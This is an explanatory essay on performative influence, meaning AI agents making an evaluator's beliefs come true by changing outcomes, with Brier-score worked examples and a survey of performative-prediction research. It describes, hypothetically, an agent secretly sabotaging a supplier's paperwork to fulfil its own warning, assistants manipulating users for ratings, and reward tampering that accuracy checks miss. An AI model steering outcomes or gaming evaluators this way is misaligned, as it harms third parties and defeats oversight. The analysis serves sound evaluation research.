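# When an AI agent makes an evaluator's beliefs true by changing the world

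## Background: evaluators, accuracy and two ways to achieve it

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built around a large language model, that takes actions towards a goal, such as writing code, placing orders or drafting reports. An evaluator is a person or system whose judgement of the agent's work is used to reward, correct or approve it. In training, the evaluator's ratings become the reward that the learning algorithm maximises. After training, the evaluator may be a manager who signs off the agent's purchases or another AI model that checks its output. In either case, the evaluator bases its judgement on beliefs about what the agent has done and what will result, and many of those beliefs come from the agent.

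This means an agent can raise its score without doing its task better. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a personal assistant that learns from its user's feedback. They argue that the assistant's actions can influence any form of feedback, because assistant and user inhabit the same world. For instance, the assistant might get its user hooked on addictive games. The user's preferences would then be easier to predict and so easier to satisfy, and the ratings would go up. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) uses the term "feedback tampering" for cases like this, in which an agent manipulates a human into giving it more positive feedback.

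Banning all influence would not solve the problem, because some influence is useful. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) gives the example of a system that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises. Such a system is designed to change the student's beliefs and would be useless if it didn't. Similarly, an agent that explains to an engineer why her bridge design is unsafe changes her mind, and probably earns a better rating for it. So an evaluator needs a test that separates honest explanation from tampering, but there is no agreed test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

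### The accuracy criterion

One candidate, the accuracy criterion, judges influence on an evaluator only by whether it makes the evaluator's beliefs more accurate. Influence is legitimate when it leaves those beliefs closer to the truth and illegitimate when it leaves them further away. This criterion has several advantages. It classifies the maths tutor's influence as legitimate and the liar's as illegitimate. It can be applied without settling whether AI agents have intentions, a question on which philosophers sharply disagree. Anyone who knows the truth can also measure the change in accuracy as a number.

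This wording is a reconstruction, and no single author has proposed it as a rule about legitimacy. The closest published idea is a measure of deception called belief misalignment, from *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had pairs of language models talk to each other. In one task, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to come to a house showing, and a short list of ones and zeros encodes the true features of the house. A separate model estimates what the buyer believes about those features before and after the conversation. To calculate belief misalignment, the researchers subtract the initial distance between the buyer's beliefs and the facts from the final distance, then divide by the number of things the seller said. A positive score means that the seller left the buyer worse informed.

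An older measure counted only how far the buyer's beliefs moved, regardless of direction, so it did not distinguish teaching from misleading. Belief misalignment fixes this by comparing the buyer's beliefs with the facts. When 20 people rated 60 of the dialogues for deception, belief misalignment had a correlation of 0.79 with their ratings, higher than any of four other measures. Abdulhai and colleagues also trained a small Llama model to keep the score low. On the house task, its belief misalignment was 77.6% lower than that of the standard instruction-tuned version.

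That is decent evidence that the measure detects deception. It is weaker evidence for a general rule about influence, because the seller in the house task can only talk and cannot change the house. A seller who could have a garage built before the viewing would have a second way to lower the score.

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, the philosopher Tarsney (2024) considers a rule of this general sort and rejects it for a different reason. What he calls an "objective" account counts speech as deceptive when it leads the listener to believe something false or contrary to the available evidence. He objects that this would let AI systems mislead people for their own good. For example, a system could conceal evidence about vaccine side effects on the grounds that people overreact to it and will hold a more reasonable view of vaccine safety without it.

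He prefers the standard of what the evaluator would judge if fully informed, which is probably the main rival to accuracy. *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* (Berger, 2026) quotes the published wording, which counts a statement as deceptive on some question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs away from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions". In these conditions, she has seen all the available and relevant information and has had adequate time to think. They are only semi-ideal so that researchers could, at least roughly, put real people in them and find out what they believe.

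Work on feedback tampering tends to take a similar approach. Kumar and colleagues judge their imaginary assistant by the user's idealised preferences as they were before any manipulation. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, start from the conditions under which the user hopes the agent's reward will come to match the intended task. By their definition, an agent tampers with its reward function when its influence makes one of those conditions fail.

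Research on persuasion often looks at how beliefs are changed rather than whether they end up accurate. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran experiments at Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants on questions of public policy, finance and health. They measured success by how far people's beliefs and behaviour changed, not by whether the beliefs became more accurate. They treat influence as manipulation when it circumvents the target's capacity to reason, and they count that as a harm even if nothing bad comes of it. On this view, someone who arrives at a true belief can still object to how she was led to it.

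*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) concedes that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, since much ordinary persuasion contains both. This makes it attractive to use a test that ignores the method of persuasion and needs only the facts and the evaluator's beliefs before and after.

### Scoring a belief

"Closer to the truth" needs a measure. The usual one for a belief that comes as a probability is the Brier loss, the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A belief of 0.9 in something that happens costs 0.1² = 0.01. The same belief in something that fails to happen costs 0.9² = 0.81. Lower is more accurate. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) puts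 a minus sign in front and treats the quantity as a utility, so that higher is better. The content is the same.)

The Brier loss is popular because it is a strictly proper scoring rule. A score has this property when its expected value is best only if the forecaster reports its real probabilities. Take a forecaster who thinks that rain has a 0.7 chance:

- Reporting 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.
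- Reporting 0.9 gives 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25.

Every figure other than 0.7 does worse, so the forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating or being too cautious. This guarantee assumes that the chance of rain stays at 0.7 whatever the forecaster reports. That assumption is reasonable for rain, but often not for deadlines, share prices or the behaviour of colleagues.

Influence passes the accuracy criterion if the evaluator's expected Brier loss is lower after it than before. The two ways to lower the loss are learning, which means fitting beliefs or predictions to the world as it is, and steering, which means moving the world towards the beliefs or predictions. The criterion does not distinguish between them.

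### Performative influence

Performative influence makes a belief or prediction true or false by changing the outcome it is about. The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance carries out the act it describes, as when a registrar pronounces a couple married.

Sometimes the evaluator changes the world by acting on a prediction. A manager who hears that a project will fail may move her best people off it, and then it fails. Sometimes third parties make the change. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) imagine a system that forecasts share prices and is rewarded for accuracy. It predicts that a company's stock will be worth nothing in a week. If enough people trust the forecast, the company may quickly go bankrupt, and the system receives its full reward. Both predictions are self-fulfilling,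 meaning that they help bring about the predicted outcome.

An agent can also predict an outcome and then bring it about itself, so nobody else has to act on the prediction or even believe it. A system that only answers questions can affect the world only through its audience, whereas an agent with access to email, files and a payment account can affect it directly.

In ordinary deception, by contrast, the agent doesn't change the world to match the belief, so the belief stays false. Berger thinks that definitions in terms of effects alone miss what is dangerous about strategic deception. On his definition, a deceiver causes someone to believe a falsehood, while itself representing it as false, and acts in order to produce that belief. An agent that makes its claim come true does not meet this definition for that claim, but it may well meet it for something else, such as who caused the outcome.

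Tampering with the instrument that records the outcome differs from performative influence because it makes the record disagree with the world. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination, and stops driving. Under performative influence, the record and the world still agree, so some measures of tampering will not detect it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), for instance, counts an episode as tampering when the feedback the agent observes differs from the true feedback by more than a set threshold. An agent that changes the outcome and leaves the feedback channel alone produces no such difference.

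Performative influence also differs from changing the evaluator's values. An agent that persuades a manager to stop caring about punctuality changes her standard but not the delivery date. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reserves the word "tampering" for deep and lasting effects, such as changes to a user's preferences, and calls shallower manipulation of ratings "feedback gaming". The distinction between performative influence and changing values blurs when the belief is about the evaluator's own future tastes. If an assistant predicts that its user will love a game and then gets him addicted to it, the change in his preferences is the outcome it predicted.

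### Three constructed examples

Three invented cases will serve to test each criterion. The probabilities are stipulated.

In the supplier example, an agent tells the evaluator that a supplier will miss a deadline and then secretly holds back the supplier's paperwork. In the report example, the agent says a report will be ready on Friday and then writes it as asked. In the outage example, the agent warns that a system will fail, and the evaluator has it repaired.

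| Example | Event | Chance without intervention | Evaluator's belief before | Evaluator's belief after | Chance after the intervention | Who intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The supplier misses the deadline | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.95 | The agent, secretly |
| Report | The report is ready on Friday | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.95 | The agent, as asked |
| Outage | The system fails | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.05 | The evaluator |

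The supplier and report examples have identical numbers. In both, the evaluator starts out roughly right, the agent moves her belief far from what the probability would have been without the agent, and the agent then acts to make the new belief accurate. Her expected Brier loss falls by the same amount, so both cases meet the accuracy criterion. But in the supplier example the agent has sabotaged a delivery, while in the report example it has done a job the evaluator gave it.

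Asking what a fully informed evaluator would believe about the event also fails to distinguish the two ways of making her belief accurate. Once the agent has withheld the paperwork, an evaluator who knew everything would expect the delay too, unless she stepped in. The two ways differ in whether she would have chosen them, since she asked for the report and would hardly have agreed to the sabotage.

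The outage example goes wrong in the opposite direction. The agent's warning is correct when given, and it moves the evaluator's belief from 0.3 to the true chance of 0.9. She then acts on the warning, which lowers the chance of an outage to 0.05 while her belief stays at 0.9. Her expected loss goes up, so by the accuracy criterion the agent should have kept quiet and let the system fail.

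## Splitting a gain in accuracy into learning and steering

If an event has chance p and the evaluator's belief in it is b, her expected Brier loss is p(1 − b)² + (1 − p)b².

In the supplier example, the agent raises b from 0.3 to 0.9 and p, the chance of a delay, from 0.2 to 0.95.

- Her expected loss at the start is 0.2 × 0.7² + 0.8 × 0.3² = 0.17.
- Her expected loss at the end is 0.95 × 0.1² + 0.05 × 0.9² = 0.05.

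Her expected loss therefore falls by 0.12.

### Did the agent's statement inform the evaluator?

To find out how much of that 0.12 came from the statement and how much from the sabotage, we can change one at a time, beginning with the evaluator's belief. If the statement leads her to put the chance of a delay at 0.9 while it is still 0.2, her expected loss rises by 0.48, from 0.17 to 0.65. Holding back the paperwork then cuts the loss from 0.65 to 0.05, a gain of 0.60. On this account, the agent badly misinformed her and then made her belief accurate by sabotaging the delivery.

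The calculation can also start with the change to the world. If the agent holds back the paperwork while she still believes 0.3, her loss rises by 0.30, from 0.17 to 0.47. The statement then lowers it to 0.05, a gain of 0.42. In this order, the statement counts as informative because the agent told her about a coming delay that she didn't expect.

Both accounts are correct, and both add up to 0.12. Whether the statement informed the evaluator depends on which world we hold fixed while she hears it. Moving her belief from 0.3 to 0.9 makes her more accurate if the chance of a delay is above 0.6, halfway between the two beliefs, and less accurate if it is below 0.6.

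An agent could get round a rule based on the real order of events. Here the agent spoke first, so its statement would count as misinformation. If it instead held back the paperwork on Monday and gave the warning on Tuesday, the statement would not, but the evaluator would be no better off. Another option is to average the two orders, as the Shapley value in game theory does to divide a joint gain. This counts the statement as a loss of 0.03 and the sabotage as a gain of 0.15. The result no longer depends on order, but averaging is only a convention, and an honest agent with the same four probabilities would get the same figures.

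Another way to split the loss avoids the question of order. The expected loss equals (b − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term, the gap, measures how far the belief is from the chance. The second term, the noise, remains even when the belief matches the chance. It is greatest when the chance is even and zero when the outcome is certain.

In the supplier example, the gap shrinks from 0.01 to 0.0025 and the noise shrinks from 0.16 to 0.0475, so about 94% of the evaluator's gain comes from the delay becoming easier to predict. Her belief was already nearly right, so if the agent had told her the true chance of 0.2 and left the paperwork alone, her loss would have fallen only from 0.17 to 0.16. The sabotage reduced her loss by 0.12, twelve times as much. Counting only the gap would not fix the criterion, because the sabotage narrows the gap too.

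### The same sums for the report and the outage

The table gives the expected loss in each example at the start, with only the belief changed, with only the world changed, and at the end.

| Example | Start | Only the belief changes | Only the world changes | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Report | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Outage | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.77 |

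By this calculation, an agent that promises a report and then writes it has "misinformed" the evaluator by 0.48 and then made up for it. No function of these four numbers can distinguish the report from the sabotage, however we split the gain.

In the outage example, the warning alone cuts the evaluator's loss from 0.45 to 0.09. The loss rises to 0.77 only because she responds sensibly to the warning by making the repair, and the warning fails the criterion as a result.

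The result depends on when one measures her loss. She would presumably revise her belief once the engineers had finished, and if she lowered it to 0.05, her loss would be about 0.05 and the warning would pass. Her revision wouldn't change the score of the warning itself, though, because the agent put 0.9 on record and the system didn't fail.

This problem arises in practice. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) describes the early warning systems that American school districts use to estimate how likely each student is to graduate. If a system correctly identifies the students at risk and the district's help works, those students graduate and the predictions look wrong.

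Medicine has examples of both kinds. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, compares two hospital models. One predicts which patients will soon be readmitted, so that staff can follow them up and prevent it. The other predicts which patients will die, and a high predicted risk can lead clinicians to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. Preventing readmissions makes the first model look less accurate, while the second can look more accurate by contributing to deaths, so a comparison based on accuracy alone would favor the mortality model.

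### Predictions that change their own data

Machine learning has a formal theory of such cases. In ordinary supervised learning, a developer looks for the model parameters, θ, that give the lowest expected loss on a distribution of data that stays the same whichever model the developer picks. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) replaces this fixed distribution with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from using the model with parameters θ. In the paper's opening example, a bank's model predicts that an applicant will probably default, so the bank charges him a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

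The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data that it itself gives rise to:

PR(θ) = the expected value of ℓ(Z; θ), where Z comes from D(θ).

Here Z is a case together with its outcome, and ℓ is the loss. The parameters appear in the loss and in the distribution, so changing the model changes both its predictions and the outcomes used to score them.

This leads to two definitions of a good model. A model is performatively stable if, on the data it produces, no other model would do better. A developer who retrains on that data gets the same model back. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, where each model is judged on the data that it would produce. The two definitions coincide when predictions don't affect outcomes.

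Perdomo and colleagues use a coin whose bias depends on the prediction to show how they differ. There are two types of coin, which are mirror images, so we need only consider the type that favours heads. If we put convenient numbers in their formula, the model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and the coin lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ, so a more confident prediction makes the coin more biased. The loss is the Brier loss.

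| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads | Actual chance of heads | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to data from before the model had any effect | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.1940 |
| Performatively stable | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.1875 |
| Performatively optimal | 0.333 | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1833 |

A developer who starts with the old data predicts 0.70, and the prediction raises the coin's chance of heads to 0.74. Retraining gives a prediction of 0.74, which raises the chance to 0.748, and so on until both settle at 0.75. The stable model is perfectly calibrated because it predicts 0.75 and 75% of the tosses land heads.

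The optimal model is less honest but more accurate. It overstates the chance of heads by 0.067, which adds 0.0044 to its loss. But the overstatement also makes the coin more lopsided, and the resulting fall in noise reduces the loss by 0.0086. As in the larger-scale supplier example, exaggerating is advantageous because the world moves part of the way towards the claim.

Retraining doesn't always converge. Perdomo and colleagues describe a case in which any prediction of at least one half prevents the event, and any lower prediction causes it. The retrained model then alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists. An evaluator who repairs a system whenever the predicted risk of failure reaches one half would create much the same situation.

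They prove that retraining converges on a single stable model if the data react weakly enough to changes in the model, relative to how sharply the loss penalises a poor choice of parameters. Under related conditions, every stable model is close to every optimal one, with a maximum distance proportional to the strength of the reaction. The distinction between stable and optimal models therefore matters little when predictions have little effect, but the theorem guarantees little when they have a large effect, as when the forecaster controls the outcome.

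The most worrying thing about a stable model, for an evaluator, is that it looks so good. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable points to echo chambers, because the data there never contradict the model. An evaluator can confirm stability by collecting fresh data and checking that retraining changes nothing. In the coin example, the stable model passes both that check and a calibration check, but neither check would reveal that the coin would have landed heads only 70% of the time without the model.

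### Learning and steering

The theory also has a version of the distinction between changing beliefs and changing the world. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, consider a video platform that predicts how long each viewer will watch a given channel. The platform can improve its predictions by finding out what people like, or by pushing them towards habits that are easier to predict, for instance by recommending addictive videos.

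To separate the two, let φ be the model already in use and θ the new one, and write R(φ, θ) for the loss of the new model on the data that the old model produced. Then

PR(θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)].

R(φ, θ), the learning term, measures how well the new model fits the world as it was before the model came into use. The bracket, the steering term, measures how much the loss changes because the world has changed. If it is negative, the change in the world has made the new model more accurate.

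Hardt and colleagues call this equation a tautology, which it is, because R(φ, θ) cancels out. Its content comes from the choice of which world to score first. Here, the new prediction is scored against the old world and then against the changed one. In that order, the supplier agent's statement worsened the score by 0.48 and the sabotage improved it by 0.60, so under this convention the evaluator learned nothing from the agent and the gain came from steering.

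The convention also explains the outage example, where learning lowers the loss by 0.36 and the repair raises it by 0.68. Someone who gave credit only for learning would approve the warning and condemn the sabotage. Unfortunately, they would also condemn the agent that wrote the report, because its promise didn't match the world as it was before the agent did the work.

By definition, no other model does better than a stable model on the data that the stable model produces, so switching to another model can't bring any gain from learning. If the switch lowers the loss, the whole improvement comes from steering. In the coin example, moving from the stable model to the optimal one raises the loss on the old tosses by 0.0069, but the change in the coin then lowers it by 0.0111, for a net gain of 0.0042. A developer who has nothing left to gain from learning and keeps pushing for accuracy is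 therefore pushing for steering, even if nobody intends it.

The developer still has to find out which way to steer people. Ordinary training on past data improves only the learning term. To reduce performative risk directly, the developer needs to know how people would react to models it hasn't used yet. Hardt and colleagues mention randomised experiments and explicit models of the reaction as ways to find out. Their point also applies to profit or any other objective a developer might steer towards.

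### Performative power

How much anyone can gain by steering depends on how far they can move the world. Hardt and colleagues define a firm's performative power as the average change it could cause in a population with the most influential action open to it. In symbols,

P = the largest value, over all available actions f, of the average over people u of the expected distance between z(u) and z_f(u).

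Here z(u) is the data point for person u as things stand, such as the hours he spends on a certain kind of video, and z_f(u) is what that data point would be if the firm took action f. The analyst chooses the population, the set of actions and the measure of distance. Someone worried about viewers might use the change in hours watched, while someone worried about the people who make the videos might use the cost of changing them to suit the ranking. The definition concerns what the firm could do, so one can apply it without knowing what the firm wants. (Measuring the quantity in practice is a separate problem.)

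They then prove a bound. Let θ_SL be the model that a firm gets from ordinary learning on past data, and θ_PO the performatively optimal model. Then

PR(θ_SL) ≤ PR(θ_PO) + 4LP,

where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. The reasoning is short. Any two models the firm could use produce data that differ by at most 2P on average, because each can move people at most P from where they are now. Scoring a model on the old data instead of its own therefore changes its loss by at most 2LP. On the old data, the learned model is at least as good as the optimal one, by construction. So comparing the two on their own data involves two such changes, which gives 4LP. If P is zero, the steering term vanishes and ordinary learning is already optimal.

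The supplier example shows the same thing with simpler numbers. Suppose the agent has so little influence over the paperwork that it can raise the chance of a delay only from 0.2 to 0.25. If it still tells the evaluator that the chance is 0.9, her loss rises from 0.17 to 0.61, and the claim fails the accuracy criterion badly. The claim would pass only if the agent raised the chance of a delay to at least 0.8. A weak agent can improve her accuracy only by moving her belief towards the actual chance. The accuracy criterion is therefore quite a good test of influence when the agent has little power over the outcome, but a poor one when it has a lot.

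Hardt and colleagues compare a firm without power to a price-taker in economics, a seller too small to affect the market price. The comparison also suggests what limits power. In a simplified market where people adapt to a firm's decisions, they find that:

- a monopoly can have considerable power, and more if it can tailor its decisions to each person;
- better alternatives for the firm's users reduce its power;
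- two firms that offer perfect substitutes can leave each other with none.

In a separate model, many firms share one population and pursue the same objective. As the number of firms grows, the outcome approaches a performatively stable point, since no single firm can move the population much. If the firms collude, they can act as one and choose a performatively optimal point. This may matter for AI agents, because a company could run many copies of one agent. Each copy might have little power over a market or a workforce, but together they could have a lot if they acted alike. This is an extrapolation, since the proofs concern firms that choose prediction models.

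### The cost to learning

Steering also makes it harder to find out how the world works. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a model changes the sample from which its developers learn. Suppose a navigation company tests a new model on drivers in San Francisco to find out how well it will work across the Bay Area. The model's predictions make some test drivers change their routes. The data no longer show how drivers behave without the model, and they may not show how other drivers would react to it.

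Their results set upper limits on how much worse a model could do on the whole population than on its sample. These limits grow with the share of people in the sample whose data change after the predictions. The researchers call this a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

They illustrate it with records from the German Federal Employment Agency. An employment office predicts who is likely to stay unemployed and offers those people job training, which helps them find work and so undermines the predictions. In a sample of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, the records of 1,816 (about 3%) had changed in at least one respect two weeks later. With 95% confidence, a model retrained on the changed data would have an error on the whole population at most 0.3 higher than its training error. A model that gave everyone an even chance would have an error of 0.69 on the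 same scale. Of the 0.3, 0.01 comes from the limited sample size and 0.29 from the 3% whose records changed.

These are worst-case guarantees, so they don't show that the model's actual error rose by close to 0.3. Rodemann and colleagues present the exercise only as an illustration, because a real application would need records of past predictions, which are rarely available. In another part of the exercise, they simulate offices that send between 1% and 50% of job seekers to training, assuming that everyone who attends finds work. The guarantee weakens as an office helps more people.

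In the worst case they describe, people in the sample behave as the model predicted while the rest of the population does the opposite, so the model looks excellent in testing and fails in general use. Similarly, a supplier agent that warns of delays and secretly causes them would build up a fine record as a forecaster, but that record would not show how accurate its warnings are for suppliers whose paperwork it never touches. Steering therefore inflates an evaluator's accuracy on the cases at hand and spoils the evidence she would use to decide how far to trust the agent on other cases.

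They advise keeping two kinds of information apart. The tightest guarantee comes from using the original model, fitted before anyone reacted to it, and using later data only to estimate how strongly people react. An evaluator could do something similar by recording what an agent predicted and how things stood before it began to act.

### From a deployed model to an agent

The definitions of learning, steering and power apply to an agent that speaks and acts, but several assumptions behind them do not. A prediction model usually affects the world through people who respond to its predictions, so choosing the model determines both what it predicts and how the world changes. But an agent can choose its words and its actions separately. The supplier agent could have told the evaluator 0.9 and left the paperwork alone, or held back the paperwork and told her nothing.

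Kim and Perdomo's framework comes closer to this, since it lets the chance of an outcome depend on both the individual case and the prediction or decision made about it. For an agent, the chance would depend on the case, the statement and the action. The statement matters in the outage example because the evaluator responds to it, but only the action matters in the supplier example.

Kim and Perdomo also point out that an accuracy score ignores whether an outcome is good. A correct forecast of failure gets the same squared error as an equally confident, correct forecast of success. Suppose that, instead of committing sabotage, the supplier agent had chased up the paperwork, cut the chance of a delay to 0.05, and told the evaluator that the chance was 0.1. The evaluator's expected loss would be 0.05, the same as with the sabotage. Kim and Perdomo show that a single model of how outcomes respond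 to decisions can serve many objectives, which would allow a user to choose between accurate forecasts and good outcomes. However, their method for learning such a model needs data from randomly assigned decisions.

A developer who wants to steer a population with a prediction model usually doesn't know the distribution map and has to learn it by experiment, which gives the population some protection. An agent that controls the paperwork may not need experiments, because it can work out from ordinary knowledge that a missing customs form will delay a shipment. Steering is probably easier for such an agent than for a recommendation system with far more users.

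The basic theory of Perdomo and colleagues also assumes that using the same model twice produces the same distribution both times. But an agent's actions can have lasting effects. A supplier who loses a contract because of one missing form may not bid for the next contract, and the evaluator's later beliefs will then be about a different market. Rodemann and colleagues allow for this by using a version of the theory in which each new distribution depends on the previous one as well as on the model.

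Performative power also needs care because it is an average. If the evaluator deals with 200 suppliers and the agent can delay only one of them, raising the chance of a delay by 0.75, its average power over the group is only 0.00375. Yet it has nearly complete control over the one delivery it has chosen to talk about. The relevant population for an agent is therefore the set of outcomes it makes claims about, which may contain only one outcome.

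Reducing an agent's power would limit how much it could gain by steering. If it can't send emails or withhold documents, it has fewer actions to choose from, and removing actions can't raise the maximum gain. But an agent that can write a report has power over whether the report exists. The permissions that let it keep its promise about Friday would also let it make an otherwise false prediction come true.

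## Self-fulfilling predictions and what scoring rules reward

Social scientists debated forecasts that alter their own outcomes long before anyone trained a prediction model. In a 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern claimed that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people who hear a forecast may respond in ways that falsify it. One of his examples was Sherlock Holmes's flight from Moriarty. If Holmes takes the train to Dover, Moriarty will catch him there, so Holmes should get off earlier. But Moriarty can predict that too, so perhaps Holmes should go to Dover after all, and so on without end.

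In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton drew attention to the opposite case, the self-fulfilling prophecy, which comes true because people believe it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) traces the later debate to Merton and explains why it mattered to social science. Researchers test a theory by checking its predictions, and if people react to those predictions, a false theory can pass and a true one can fail.

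Philosophers disagree about which predictions count as self-fulfilling. On the most popular definition, a prediction is self-fulfilling if the way someone spread it helped make it true. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, objects with the case of a scholar who predicts how many papers will appear in a certain kind of journal. The scholar publishes the prediction in one of those journals, and the extra paper makes the total right. Nobody has reacted to the prediction, and Harel wants to reserve the concept for cases in which people believe a prediction and change their behaviour. The supplier example is performative influence, but by Harel's standard it contains no self-fulfilling prediction, since the sabotage works whether or not anyone believes the warning.

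### Whether a correct public forecast exists

Two replies to Morgenstern's doubt appeared in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, considered commodity prices, and Herbert Simon considered the effect of polls on elections. Suppose a forecaster announces a price P, suppliers adjust their plans, and the price turns out to be R(P). If R(P) = P, the forecast is still correct after people have acted on it, and P is called a fixed point. Both papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that such a point exists if the quantities are bounded and the reaction is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

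The proof for a single probability takes only a few lines and uses the difference f(p) − p, where f(p) is the chance of the event once the forecaster has announced p.

- At p = 0 the difference can't be negative, because no chance is below 0.
- At p = 1 it can't be positive, because no chance is above 1.
- If f is continuous, the difference changes without jumps from one end to the other, so it must equal zero somewhere.

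A forecast is correct when the difference between it and the probability that results from making it is zero. On a graph of the resulting probability against the forecast, this happens where the curve meets the diagonal. A curve that runs from the left edge of the square to the right edge without a break has to meet the diagonal.

Suppose the evaluator in the outage example spends more on repairs the more serious the warning is. If the agent announces no risk, she does nothing and the chance of failure stays at 0.9. If it announces a 0.9 chance, her repairs lower the actual chance to 0.05. Between these two points, the actual chance falls linearly as the announced chance rises, and the two are equal at about 0.46. An agent that announces 0.46 therefore prompts limited repairs and makes a correct forecast. Announcing 0.9 is far less accurate but leaves the system much safer.

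Morgenstern was therefore wrong to think that reactions to forecasts must always falsify them. But the theorem doesn't show how to find the correct forecast. Palacio-Vera points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know R, including how far suppliers will believe the announcement, and may never learn this. Continuity isn't always a safe assumption either. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Harel also concludes that self-defeating reactions sometimes make prediction impossible, but Grunberg (1986) maintained in *Predictability and Reflexivity* that at least one correct prediction exists in most such cases.

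Palacio-Vera's model gives a better idea of when the difficulty is serious. In it, "hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, and "trackers" do the same as they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. With enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible if the forecaster could have made a correct private one, so the forecaster mainly needs to understand the situation. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster completely, a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one isn't. The forecaster then needs credibility and hardly any knowledge, and an evaluator who sees only its record of successes could easily mistake this credibility for knowledge.

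### Finding a correct forecast

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a forecaster can always find accurate predictions efficiently, however people react to them. Predictions count as accurate if the average of c(x, p)(y − p) is close to zero for every function c in a chosen set of tests, where x is a person's features, p is the prediction made from them, and y is the outcome. If the set contains only the constant 1, the average prediction has to match the average outcome, as in the 1954 papers. Other tests check the predictions for particular groups of people or levels of risk.

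The method builds on an older kind of algorithm that makes a long series of predictions and stays calibrated even when an opponent sees each prediction before choosing the outcome. A population that reacts to forecasts can't be harder to handle than that opponent. Perdomo runs the algorithm on n real cases and stores the prediction rule from each round. For each new case, the final predictor picks one of the stored rules at random. Its error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in ordinary learning, where predictions don't affect outcomes.

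This answers Palacio-Vera's complaint about information, because the forecaster no longer has to know R, although it does have to issue a great many forecasts and observe how people react. The result also covers discontinuous reactions, which earlier results on performative stability excluded. For example, schools often give extra attention to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a fixed threshold.

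The random choice of rule is essential when there is no fixed point, but it makes the guarantee weaker than it sounds. The evaluator in the last section repairs a system whenever the predicted risk of failure reaches 0.5. With the numbers from the outage example, the chance of failure is 0.05 if the system is repaired and 0.9 if it isn't, so no single forecast is correct. But an agent can forecast 0.499 on 53% of occasions and 0.5 on the rest. The system then fails about half the time overall, as forecast, and the forecasts pass any test that treats nearly equal forecasts nearly alike. Yet the system fails on 90% of the occasions when the agent says 0.499 and on 5% of those when it says 0.5. An evaluator who relied on these forecasts would be deciding almost at random whether to make repairs.

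Perdomo stresses that accurate predictions in his sense may be undesirable. In his example, the chance of the event is 0.01 above the forecast if the forecast is at most one half, and 0.01 below it otherwise. A predictor that chooses randomly between one half and a figure just above it is correct on average, and it can come as close as desired to passing every bounded, continuous test. Yet its expected squared error is about 0.25, essentially the worst possible here. Forecasting 0 or 1 would make the outcome nearly certain and reduce the error to 0.01.

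Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes as well as match them. That follows if a good predictor is one with a low squared error, but the error does not show which outcome to steer toward. If a forecast of 0 makes the event happen 1% of the time and a forecast of 1 makes it happen 99% of the time, both forecasts get the same score. Perdomo accepts that the goals of social prediction, and the loss functions that express them, need rethinking.

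### Three correct forecasts of a bank run

Even when fixed points exist, there may be several. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the system announces a probability p, the chance of a run becomes

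f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so each of these forecasts is exactly right if the newspaper prints it. All three would do equally well on a calibration check, but the bank is probably safe under one and will probably collapse under another.

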